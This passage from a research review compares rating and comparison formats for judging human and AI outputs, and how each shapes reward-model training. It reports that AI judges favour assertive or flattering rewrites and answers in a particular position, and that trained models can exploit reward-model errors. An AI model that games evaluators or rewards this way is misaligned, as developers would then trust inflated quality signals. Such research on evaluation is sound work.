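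The participants first suggested 41 priorities. Eighteen people were then randomly assigned to a rating group and 18 to a ranking group. In the second round, raters scored each priority from 1 to 7, while rankers ordered the priorities within nine short lists, each on one theme. In the third round, each group reconsidered its 16 most promising priorities. Thirty people completed the survey.

The raters and the rankers chose the same top six priorities, though in different orders, and shared eight of their top ten. For the 11 priorities that both groups reconsidered, the agreement between the two orders was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But each group's seventh priority, which for the raters was better collaboration with pharmacists, was missing from the other group's final 16.

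The short lists may explain some of these differences. A ranker had to put some priorities in the bottom half of each list, even if everything on it was important, while a rater could give every priority a 7. Also, no two groups in the trial used the same format. Two small groups of raters would have disagreed somewhat too, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement the format caused.

The rankers found their task harder. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 7 (very easy), their median answer was 4, compared with 6 for the raters. They also took an average of 21 minutes on the third round, while the raters took 12, although this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). In the second round, 47% of rankers and 78% of raters gave reasons for their answers. A Delphi survey relies on participants learning from one another's reasons, so a harder format could make the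 later rounds less useful even if each person's judgement is just as good.

### Why the results conflict

The sharpest conflict is between Shah and colleagues, who found comparisons less noisy than scores, and Cui and colleagues, who found scoring better than ranking. The number of items is the best-supported explanation because Cui and colleagues varied it experimentally. When they reduced the number of ideas from eight to three, which cut the number of pairs from 28 to 3, the advantage of scoring disappeared.

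The number of items should matter much less for pairwise comparisons. A judge who compares two items faces the same task whether the whole set contains three or three hundred, and the number of items cancels out of Shah and colleagues' formulas. When judges compare more than two items at once, Shah and colleagues expect the noise in each choice to grow with the number being compared. They also cite a recommendation to compare no more than seven at once, and Cui and colleagues' larger set was just above that limit.

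This suggests that comparing pairs is accurate where ranking a full list is not, but none of these experiments tested that directly, and they used different people, items and measures. A direct test would add a third group to the experiment with eight ideas and have it judge them in pairs. Long rankings can also be accurate, as Kemp and Grace's experiment with 25 lines showed.

Cui and colleagues also varied the information available, so we can be fairly confident that more information helped their rankers. It's less clear how much the available information explains the other results. Shah and colleagues' workers could see everything they needed, such as both circles or both photographs, which may have helped the workers who made comparisons, but no one varied the information in those tasks.

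The explanation based on effort has weaker support. Cui and colleagues measured how long participants took, but participants chose their own pace. Someone who finds the ideas interesting might take longer and also judge better, without the extra time causing the better judgement. An experiment could test whether time matters by giving some rankers a strict limit. The results on line lengths fit the idea that people can rank well if they take the time, but Vanhove found no evidence that mental load explained differences in accuracy between two rating formats.

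As with the answers about the Moon, the measure of success can change which format looks more accurate. A judge who ranks eight ideas perfectly except for swapping the top two gets 27 of the 28 pairs right but misses the best idea. Another judge, who puts the best idea first but reverses the other seven, finds the best idea with only 7 pairs right. Shah and colleagues mostly counted pairs, while Cui and colleagues counted successful selections. Researchers can check the effect of the measure without a new experiment by applying several measures to the same answers. In the spelling task, the scores gave slightly better values and the comparisons gave a better order. Cui and colleagues' count of successful selections doesn't show whether their rankers would also have done worse on a count of pairs.

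Finally, some standards of accuracy favour relative judgements. A later ranking naturally matches best-worst choices, and percentiles remove differences in leniency that count against ratings. Tasks with correct answers have less of this problem, although Shah and colleagues still judged scores by the order they implied in their main measure. This point about standards is again an interpretation based on comparing studies.

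### Measuring bias and mental load together

None of these experiments measured both close-to-average bias and mental load. Shah and colleagues recorded time and errors, but not how much the scorers compressed the differences between items. Feeney and colleagues studied leniency and accuracy. Vanhove measured load and accuracy but did not include a ranking format.

Del Grande and Kaczorowski came closest to testing for close-to-average bias. They measured how difficult each format was and noticed that ratings of the top priorities bunched together near the upper end of the scale. But this bunching is different from close-to-average bias, and without a correct order of priorities, they couldn't test whether the ratings were too close together or the priorities really were almost equally important.

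We don't know whether tired or overloaded judges compress their scores more. The shrinkage formula gives a reason to expect it, because a distracted judge forms a noisier impression and should keep scores closer to the average. Researchers could test this by having people score and rank items of known quality, with some of the people remembering a seven-digit number as they judge. If load increases compression, the slope of scores against true quality should be lower for those people. Their rankings would show whether load also makes the order less accurate or mainly compresses the scores.

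## How the format changes judgements of AI outputs

Results from studies of circles, faces or grant applications may not apply to AI outputs, which are often long and close in quality, and many of which are judged by AI. In some studies of AI outputs, judges see two answers together and give each a score. These studies help separate the effect of seeing two answers at once from the effect of choosing the better one.

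### Ratings and rankings of the same answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and rankings of answers that Alpaca-7B, a small language model, gave to everyday instructions. Thirteen online workers rated single answers from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw two answers and chose the better one or called them equal. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, also did both tasks.

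The researchers then turned the ratings into preferences. If one answer had a 5 and the other a 4, the first counted as preferred, and two equal ratings counted as a tie. These preferences differed from the direct ones for 59.4% of 500 pairs judged by people and 58% of about 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo. (The paper's introduction gives the two figures the other way round.)

| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
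|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Equal in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| A winner in one format, equal in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ties account for most of the disagreement between ratings and rankings. People favored opposite outputs in the two formats for only about one pair in seven. When there was no tie in either format, people chose the same winner in both 66% of the time and the model did so 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

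Part of the human disagreement is probably ordinary noise. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's choices with the majority of three others in the same format, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. The ratings and rankings in the table agree 63.1% of the time under the same rule, so people who used different formats agreed about as well as people who used the same one. The comparison isn't exact, because the table combines three people's answers in each format, and two groups of three should agree better than one person and a group. The format may therefore still have an effect, but a smaller one than 59.4% suggests.

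Differences between people can't explain GPT-3.5-Turbo's results. However, the prompt made the model choose one answer or the other, so it couldn't call a pair equal. The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and recorded "equal" when the model's choice changed. The order of the answers therefore decided the winner in the 47% of pairs ranked as equal. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and rankings disagreed for 50% of pairs.

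Pairs of answers with different winners under rating and ranking had closer ratings than pairs with the same winner under both. Bansal and colleagues suggest that when two answers are close, people give more weight to different aspects when rating than when ranking. In one of their examples, people who ranked preferred a dense answer to a dull one, while people who rated marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions.

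In a further test, people saw two answers together and rated both from 1 to 7. For 58% of 500 pairs, these ratings implied a different preference from the separate ratings. Seeing the answers together may have changed people's standards, even though they were still rating. But the researchers didn't have people repeat the separate ratings, so the test can't show how much disagreement noise alone would produce.

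### Evaluation can favour the format used for selection

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the format also affects which system looks better. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. Using both formats, people judged the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each selection method raised the win rate above that of a randomly chosen Alpaca answer.

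| How people evaluated the answers | Selected by ratings | Selected by rankings |
|---|---|---|
| By ranking | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Answers selected by rankings looked clearly better when people ranked them, while answers selected by ratings had a small lead when people rated them. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the system built with the same format. The evidence is weaker for ratings, where the lead of 0.7 points amounts to about four of the 553 instructions and could easily be chance.

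Ties may also have made the differences look smaller under rating. Each tie counted as half a win, so frequent ties pull every system's result towards 50%. In the earlier test, 41% of pairs tied in people's ratings and 31% in their rankings. The safer conclusion is that a developer who evaluates only by ranking could see a large gain that almost disappears under rating.

### Newer studies of people

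Few human studies since then have randomly assigned people to either rate or compare the same AI outputs. Some studies that compare formats are very small, such as the one mentioned earlier with five annotators per format. Most of the newer evidence comes from studies in which the same people use several formats.

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge machine translations in three ways: marking each error in a single translation, marking errors in two translations side by side, or choosing the better of two. In the first two, a translation's score depended on the number and seriousness of its errors. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways. The table shows how well they agreed about which translation was better, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

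| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Marking errors in two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Choosing a winner improved agreement only slightly. Agreement improved most when translators saw both translations and still marked the errors in each. Song and colleagues suggest that only choosing a winner takes more mental effort because translators have to weigh accuracy, style and other aspects all at once.

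The side-by-side view also made the translators more consistent. When two translations contained the same error, translators who saw them separately often marked it in one and missed it in the other. For Chinese, translators marked the same words in both translations 27% of the time when they saw them separately and 68% of the time when they saw them side by side. For German, the figures were 45% and 79%. Consistency also rose between translations they never saw together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese and from 46% to 64% for German. Working side by side may have given them a steadier idea of what counts as an error.

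Choosing the better translation cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. Both methods led to similar conclusions about which translation system was better, but choosing was worse at detecting subtle differences.

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) examined how people's ratings relate to their own choices. They had 94 people judge pairs of AI responses to 100 prompts. About half read the responses, and the others heard a synthetic voice speak the same words. Participants rated each response from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the numbers, then chose one of the pair or declared a tie.

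When people picked a winner between two written responses, their ratings of the two differed by 41.7 points on average, with a median of 34. For spoken responses, the average difference was 27.9 points and the median was 20. Ratings of pairs that people called ties differed by only 3 or 4 points. The same choice can therefore reflect a smaller difference in ratings for audio than for text, although these are typical gaps, not the smallest gap at which people would pick a winner.

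Participants rated the response they read or heard second slightly higher, by an estimated 2.6 points, and this effect did not clearly differ between text and audio. It is small compared with the usual gap between the winning and losing responses, but it could decide which response wins when the ratings are close. Broukhim and colleagues varied the order, so the effect should largely cancel out in their averages.

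Readers and listeners rated the same pairs of responses but agreed on the higher-rated one for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Whether people read or hear an answer can therefore matter as much as the scale they use to judge it.

Comparing good answers is hard for people too. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), 20 graduate students compared answers to 50 questions. Their choices often conflicted, especially on the harder questions. Different students judged each pair in each order, so the conflicts include differences of opinion as well as the effect of order.

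### AI judges that score one answer or two

The number of answers in the prompt strongly affects AI judges. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models as judges of answers in 47 language varieties. The models graded how native-like each answer was from 1 to 5, following written descriptions of the grades. They saw either one answer or two at a time, but always graded each answer rather than naming a winner. The researchers then used the grades to work out which answer each judge preferred, or whether the two tied, and checked this against human grades.

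| Judge | One answer | One answer, with three graded examples | Two answers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7% | 44.0% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | 42.9% | 45.9% | 58.0% |
| o3 | 45.1% | 44.7% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9% | 37.2% | 50.5% |

With three possible outcomes, random guessing would be right 33% of the time, so single grades were not much better than guessing. Seeing a second answer helped every judge far more than seeing three graded examples. It also brought the judges' grades closer to people's grades, so it helped them use the scale as well as order the pair. Detailed descriptions of the grades helped mostly when the judge saw only one answer. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that a judge needs either a description or another answer to anchor its grades.

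The test favours the paired condition because the human annotators had also seen both answers when they graded them. Only an AI judge given both answers was doing the same task as the people it had to match. An AI judge given one answer might agree more closely with people who had also seen only one.

Picking the better of two answers is a separate step from comparing them, and the judge can also say how much better it is. In the paired ranking prompt from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the judge writes a short comparison and then calls one answer slightly or significantly better, or declares a tie.

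Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, report that direct comparison was 4.5 times less noisy than scoring. They had Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, judge creative writing that experts had already rated from 1 to 5. For scores, the researchers estimated the noise as

√2 × 0.707 / 0.028 ≈ 35.7

Here 0.707 is the typical distance of the scores from the fitted line, √2 accounts for subtracting two scores, and 0.028 is the slope of the scores against the experts' ratings. These scores were far more compressed than GPT-5-mini's in the typing experiment, where the slope was about 0.5. The estimated noise for comparisons of texts one point apart was 7.85.

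This judge was bad at assessing creative writing in both formats, and the factor of 4.5 makes the difference between them look larger than it is. The judge's scores explained only 0.3% of the variation in the experts' ratings of 1,086 texts, a relationship so weak that it could be chance. When a slope is this close to zero, a tiny change in it produces a huge change in the noise estimate. For texts one point apart, the two noise estimates imply that scores would find the better one 51% of the time and comparisons 55%. Even for texts four points apart, the widest gap possible, the comparisons were right only 56% of the time, although there were just 53 such pairs.

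### Ties can hide real differences

AI judges often give tied scores because they use few of the numbers available. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges assess 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts in five formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, between 75% and almost 100% of the judges' scores were multiples of five. The researchers calculated that this scale was equivalent to only 7 to 10 equally used levels, compared with 3 or 4 for a scale from 1 to 5.

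The table shows the results for one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The middle column shows the share of prompts for which two or more answers tied for first place. The last column shows how often the judge's top answer was also a top answer by GPT-4's scores, with ties broken at random. An answer picked at random would be a top answer by GPT-4's scores 36% of the time.

| Format | Tie for first place | Agreement on the top answer |
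|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 78% | 51% |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 60% | 58% |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 45% | 61% |
| Comparison with one fixed answer | 23% | 53% |
| Comparison of every pair | 5% | 54% |

The format affected how often scores tied much more than the judge did. Finer scales did better, but comparisons did worse than either numerical scale despite having fewer ties. The test was unfair to comparisons because Gondara and colleagues did not balance the order of the answers, and GPT-4's scores are themselves ratings. They also trained small models on the answers DeepSeek had selected and could not detect which format gave the best results.

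Comparing answers directly can reveal differences that tied scores hide. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100, using only about 20 different scores, and also compared 7,000 pairs. For 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although one answer was better by the study's reference standard. When GPT-5 compared these pairs, it named a winner 97.9% of the time, and its accuracy was 78.5%.

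A judge may also name a winner when two answers hardly differ in quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated the same comparisons several times with two small OpenAI models. On a 10-point scale, the scores of the paired answers differed by an average of 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. Both models still named winners, and the winner often changed between repetitions when the scores were almost equal.

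These unstable choices may do less harm than they seem to. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that close pairs cause much of the inconsistency that researchers measure but often matter least for the overall ranking. If a judge reverses the third- and fourth-best of fifty answers, the rest of the order can still be right. The mistake matters more when a developer must choose between only two answers.

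### The order of the answers

Many AI judges favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, which is called position bias. Judges who score a single answer can't show it. Gondara and colleagues measured it by showing the same pair in both orders. The judge gave a verdict from +2, if the answer shown first was much better, to −2, if the other one was. If q is the judge's preference for a particular answer and b is its preference for the first position, then

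- verdict with that answer first = q + b
- verdict with that answer second = −q + b

Half the sum of the two verdicts is b, the judge's preference for the first position, and half the difference is q, the judge's preference for the answer itself. If a judge gives +2 when an answer comes first and 0 when it comes second, b and q are both 1, so the two preferences are equally strong.

The average b was −0.33 for DeepSeek and Qwen3.5-9B, which favoured the second position, and +0.89 for Nemotron-3-Nano, which favoured the first. When comparing two identical answers, DeepSeek and Qwen declared a tie at least 95% of the time, but Nemotron did so only 42% of the time.

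A small bias can add up if the same answer always comes first. When the judges compared every pair, the first answer on each list always came first in its pairs. Among prompts with four answers, Nemotron selected the first on the list 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek selected the last 44.6% of the time. Without position bias, each figure should be about 25%.

Developers can show every pair in both orders, then either average the judgements or treat a changed choice as a tie, as Bansal and colleagues did. Either method doubles the number of judgements. Averaging removes a constant preference for one position, but it can't make a judge like Nemotron reliable, because its remaining preferences were only weakly related to quality.

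Comparisons can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C, but then prefer C to A. Scores can't form such a cycle, because numbers always have an order. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes these cycles, as well as cases where the lower-scored answer wins the comparison. It found that most contradictions between comparisons came from ties, as when a judge finds A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C.

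### Irrelevant features sway comparisons more than scores

The main case against comparisons is that they make AI judges pay too much attention to style. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *The Comparative Trap* that AI judges preferred wordy and authoritative answers more strongly when they compared two outputs than when they scored each one alone.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this more directly with four open models as judges, two small and two large. They first recorded which of two answers each judge preferred. Then another model, told not to change the facts, rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more complicated or more flattering. The table shows how often the rewritten answer then won.

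| Change to the losing answer | Comparing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More complicated language | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The difference appeared in all four judges, and the large models were not clearly more resistant than the small ones. But these answers came from open-ended conversations, where a change in tone may also change quality. For example, a confident answer may be easier to follow. The experiment also had no neutral rewrite, which would have shown how many winners change when the wording changes without extra assertiveness or flattery.

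Their other test used a clearer standard. Judges assessed only whether an answer followed formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, which software could check. When both answers followed all the instructions, the correct verdict was a tie. Scores tied for 85% to 93% of these pairs, but comparisons tied for only 2% to 7%, even though the prompt allowed ties and told the judge to ignore everything except the format. In most of these comparisons, the judges therefore chose a winner for reasons unrelated to format.

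The researchers then paired a correct answer with one that broke one, two or three instructions. Both formats usually identified the correct answer when the two answers had the same tone. When the faulty answer was more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions. Scores stayed about as accurate as before.

This weakness could affect public rankings of AI models, many of which rely on comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues took the three lowest-ranked models in a set of six and made their answers more assertive. These models rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons and much less in one based on scores. A developer could climb a comparison-based ranking by changing its model's tone without making the answers more accurate.

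The experiments were limited to models from 2024 and three kinds of style. The researchers also excluded OpenAI's models as judges, partly because those models showed strong position bias. The finding is still well supported for the judges they used, since it appears both in conversations and in a task with correct answers.

### Why comparison sharpens both kinds of difference

Coarse scores can hide small differences between answers, which helps reconcile the evidence for and against comparison. Suppose an AI judge assigns each answer an internal value equal to the answer's quality plus a small bonus for a confident tone. The judge rounds this value to a whole number when it scores an answer, but when it compares two answers, it picks the one with the higher unrounded value.

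| Pair | Impressions | Scores | Winner of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 5.0 and 5.3, same tone | 5.0 and 5.3 | 5 and 5 | The second, correctly |
| Quality 5.0 and 5.0, second more confident | 5.0 and 5.3 | 5 and 5 | The second, but they are equal |
| Quality 5.3 and 5.0, second more confident | 5.3 and 5.4 | 5 and 5 | The second, wrongly |

Rounding removes the small difference in every row, whether it comes from quality or tone, while comparison keeps it. GPT-5's success with tied scores resembles the first row, and the tests with equally good answers resemble the second. Scores may therefore appear resistant to style largely because they are insensitive to small differences of any kind.

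Rounding can't be the whole explanation, though. In the formatting test, judges correctly scored many answers above assertive answers that broke an instruction. If they had relied on the same impressions when comparing answers, they would have judged those pairs correctly too. Their lower accuracy in comparisons suggests that tone influences judges more when they see both answers.

A likely reason is that a side-by-side view draws attention to whatever differs between two items. Likewise, people gave more weight to the number of entries when they saw both music dictionaries together. An error in only one of two translations stands out, which helps the translator, but so does a difference in tone between two answers that contain the same facts. Nobody has tested this explanation directly in AI judges, whose "attention" may not work like a person's.

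The explanation also suggests that having the judge examine each answer alone before comparing them could keep the benefit and reduce the harm. Jeong and colleagues built such a method, PRePair, in which the judge writes its reasoning about each answer separately and then uses both sets of notes to choose. The method reduced the effect of superficial features on a test designed to mislead judges and beat single scoring on an ordinary test. Song and colleagues' translators had a similar advantage when they marked the errors in each of two translations, because they had to find specific faults instead of relying on a general impression.

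### Wording and scale affect both formats

Scores also have weaknesses when the prompt changes. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) tested three models that return only choices, scores and probabilities. The models made 702,000 judgements of jokes, helpful responses and summaries. The researchers changed only how they presented the texts.

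False information about other people's opinions strongly affected the models both when they compared two texts and when they scored one text at a time. For the comparisons, the prompt stated that 80% of readers had preferred one text and 20% the other. When the researchers swapped these figures, a model called Perplexity Decider changed its choice for 40% of the pairs of jokes. It changed fewer than 0.1% of its choices when they repeated the question unchanged, so a judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still easy to influence. All three models also gave a text higher scores when told that readers had rated it high instead of low. The increase ranged from 3% to 21% of the length of the scale.

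The wording of a comparison also affects judgements. Agrawal and Mamidi asked the models which text was worse and treated the other as the winner. Clef Flash, a Cloudflare model, chose the same response as both the more helpful and the less helpful one in 68% of pairs. A developer can detect this problem by asking both questions about a small sample of pairs.

Changing the rating scale mainly affected how high the scores were. With seven levels instead of the original four, a model called Jev scored jokes lower by 7.6% of the scale. But the order of its scores barely changed on other scales, with rank correlations between 0.96 and almost 1. The order of Clef Flash's scores for summaries was less stable, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.94. A new scale might therefore leave a ranking of answers nearly unchanged but alter how many of them pass a fixed threshold.

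The range of a rating scale also affects how well AI judges agree with people. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six AI models score 150 items on three scales. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the students' and the models' average scores was 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.81 from 0 to 10 and 0.84 from 0 to 100. Everyone could use fractions on every scale, so the differences didn't come from the number of points available.

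The type of task affected agreement much more than the scale did. On the scale from 0 to 5, agreement was 0.91 for judging whether two sentences had similar meanings but only 0.52 for judging open-ended conversations. The best scale also varied by task, and for conversations it was 0 to 10. Each type of task had just 25 items, so small differences between scales could be due to chance. A developer choosing a scale for a particular task would do better to test a few on answers that people have already scored than to adopt the one that did best overall.

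## Turning ratings and comparisons into signals for training and oversight

Developers can train a reward model on either ratings or comparisons. The two methods use different formulas, and a biased judge affects them differently.

### From judgements to rewards

A reward model is usually a language model whose last step outputs a single number, the reward, instead of the next word. Training adjusts the model until its rewards fit people's judgements as closely as possible.

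For comparisons, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, write it with a strength p for each item:

probability that A wins = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

An item with a strength of 3 therefore beats an item with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. The reward r is the natural logarithm of the strength, which turns the formula into

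probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability of preferring one response over the other depends only on the gap between their rewards. A 75% preference implies a gap of ln 3 (about 1.1), and a 90% preference a gap of ln 9 (about 2.2).

Training starts from individual choices, not from these percentages. For each choice, the loss is

−ln(probability the reward model gave to the answer the judge chose)

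Suppose judges pick A in 75 of 100 comparisons with B. The table shows the average loss for different reward gaps.

| Gap between A and B | Predicted share for A | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.599 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.562 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.627 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.799 |

The loss is lowest when the predicted share matches the real one. If all 100 judges picked A, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so the choices alone would not limit the gap. Developers rarely have 100 judgements of the same pair, so the reward model has to estimate the probabilities from a few judgements on each of many similar pairs.

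The usual method for ratings is regression, which minimizes the squared difference between the reward and the score. If three people rate an answer 3, 4 and 5, the best reward is their average, 4. These rewards have the same units as the rating scale, so a gap of 1.1 between two answers means that people score one about a point higher. Under Bradley-Terry, the same gap means that they choose it about three times as often as the other.

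### Why early systems used comparisons

Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train simulated robots and game-playing agents in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). A person looked at two short segments of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. Software fitted a reward function to these choices and trained the agent to earn a high reward.

The researchers also tried regression, using each segment's true total reward instead of a choice between two segments. According to Vitalab's *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2024), a summary of the paper, comparisons gave better results in every task except the game Breakout. The scores came from the simulation and contained no human error, so biased scoring can't explain the result. Comparisons can evidently be easier to learn from even when the scores are perfect, at least in tasks like these.

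*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT, a language model that was a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. One ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, so OpenAI could collect comparisons faster than by asking about each pair separately.

### Tests on the same data

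Earlier public datasets contained different answers in each format, so researchers could not use them to tell whether ratings or comparisons trained better reward models for language. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both for the same answers. Annotators first scored two answers to a prompt on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They then had to choose the better answer, with no option to call the two equal, and say whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

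The researchers trained reward models on both kinds of judgement, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 questions in which a reward model has to pick the better of two answers.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, using only which answer won | 91.5 |
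| Bradley-Terry, giving strong preferences more weight | 92.7 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much better the annotators thought the winner was. Comparisons did worse than scores when training ignored this information, but the two formats were almost equal when it was included. The difference of 0.3 points is only about nine questions if all count equally. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether training uses everything the annotators recorded.

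Combining the formats gave a modest improvement. The researchers then extended the change between the regression model and the combined model by a factor of about 1.5, which raised the score to 94.1. They found that factor by trying more than twenty values, so some of the gain may be luck.

Ratings and comparisons complement each other because comparisons can capture preferences that scores miss. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Bradley-Terry models trained on preferences derived from the scores also performed worse than those trained on direct preferences.

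This is the best available test of the two formats for training, but it has limits. The annotators had already scored both answers when they compared them, so the scoring may have influenced the comparisons. The researchers also removed many pairs on which annotators disagreed, including the 22% whose average preference rounded to zero. RewardBench tests only whether rewards put two answers in the right order, so a reward model could get a perfect score without showing whether either answer was good.

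Later studies have mostly tested a different choice, between pointwise reward models, which score each answer separately, and pairwise ones, which take in both answers and predict the winner. Both kinds can learn from comparisons. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) trained both on preferences between images of vehicles in generated driving scenes. The pairwise model predicted the preferred image in 95% of test cases and the pointwise model in 91%. Wang and colleagues found that pointwise models did better on text. Their pairwise models, most of which wrote out a comparison before naming a winner, scored 90.0 or less on RewardBench. The tasks and models differ too much for the two results to settle which kind is better in general.

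### What developers report now

Many systems described in publications from 2025 and 2026 learn from comparisons but produce scores. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the repeated improvement of chatbots already in public use, reports training both pointwise and pairwise reward models on preference data. The developers use the pointwise scores to train the chatbot. They evaluate it with both kinds of reward model, which makes it harder for the chatbot to look good by exploiting the errors of one.

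A major reason for training on scores is that scoring requires fewer judgements than comparing every pair of answers. Many training methods generate a group of answers to each prompt and need a measure of each answer's quality. *RewardAnything* (2025) gives the example of ten answers, which need 10 scores but form 45 pairs. With 100,000 prompts, that is a million scores or 4.5 million comparisons. Pairwise verdicts may also change when the order of the answers is swapped. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on reward models for generated images, therefore trains the generator on a separate score for each image. It also uses comparisons to train the reward model, so that the model can tell similar images apart.

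*PaTaRM* (2025) uses only preference data to train a language model to score answers. For each prompt, the model writes criteria and uses them to score the preferred and the rejected answer several times. Training rewards the model when the preferred answer gets the higher score. This avoids the expense of collecting absolute scores from people, but no person has defined what a given score should mean.

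*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes an economic shift from human feedback to feedback from AI judges. Published accounts cover too few systems to show how much feedback the largest developers collect as ratings and how much as comparisons, or how much of it still comes from people.

### What biased judgements do to rewards

Training for a high reward can push a model towards strange answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting away from the starting model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The developer chooses a number, β, that scales the penalty.

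Imagine a model that starts out giving answer A half the time and answer B the other half. If p is the new probability of A, training maximises

p × r(A) + (1 − p) × r(B) − β × [p × ln(2p) + (1 − p) × ln(2(1 − p))]

The part in square brackets measures the drift, and it is zero when p is still one half. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (r(A) − r(B)) / β

The result depends only on the reward gap divided by β, so halving the gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty. The table shows this for two answers that deserve 6 and 4, with 5 as the average quality.

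| Judge | Scores for A and B | β | Share of A after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 6 and 4 | 1 | 88% |
| Halves distances from the average | 5.5 and 4.5 | 1 | 73% |
| Accurate, with twice the penalty | 6 and 4 | 2 | 73% |
| One point too lenient | 7 and 5 | 1 | 88% |

A developer can correct for uniform compression by stretching the scores or lowering β. Most developers choose β by trying several values, so they may correct for compression without noticing it. Scoring every output too high by the same amount makes no difference unless scores reach the top of the scale.

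Compression does more damage when it varies from subject to subject, because the model then improves least where its judges are least certain. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that judges' scores keep a quarter of each difference in quality between answers about tax but 80% between answers about cooking. A two-point difference becomes 0.5 points for tax and 1.6 for cooking. With β at 1, the model gives the better tax answer 62% of the time and the better cooking answer 83% of the time. Multiplying all the scores by four would restore the two-point gap for tax but widen the cooking gap to 6.4 points, and the model would then give the better cooking answer almost every time.

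Scaling the rewards separately for each prompt removes this kind of distortion. GRPO, a widely used training method, normally does this by dividing the rewards for a group of answers by their standard deviation. But this also magnifies meaningless differences when all the answers are about equally good. And it can't help when judges hedge by different amounts on two answers to the same prompt, because that can put the answers in the wrong order.

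Comparisons avoid errors that come from how judges use a scale, including most miscalibration between judges. But they still give a weaker training signal on difficult subjects, because uncertainty shrinks the gap between the rewards for two outputs. If 75% of careful judges prefer output A to output B, but a fifth of all judgements are random guesses, A's share falls to 70% and the reward gap falls from 1.1 to 0.85. For a subject that judges barely understand, the share may be close to 50% and the gap close to zero.

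Bradley-Terry rewards also treat a large majority as a large difference in quality. If nearly all judges prefer the answer with neater formatting, formatting can earn a larger reward than a serious improvement that few judges notice. Recording the strength of each preference, as Wang and colleagues did, should reduce this problem.

### Why some decisions need an absolute standard

Comparisons can't show how good answers are in absolute terms, and neither can the Bradley-Terry rewards fitted to them. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 fit a set of comparisons exactly as well as rewards of 101, 100 and 99.

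OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's rewards so that answers written by its annotators averaged zero across prompts. But people had only compared answers to the same prompt, so the rewards for one prompt could still be too high or too low relative to those for another. An answer with a reward of 0.5 may therefore be no better than what a person would have written for that prompt.

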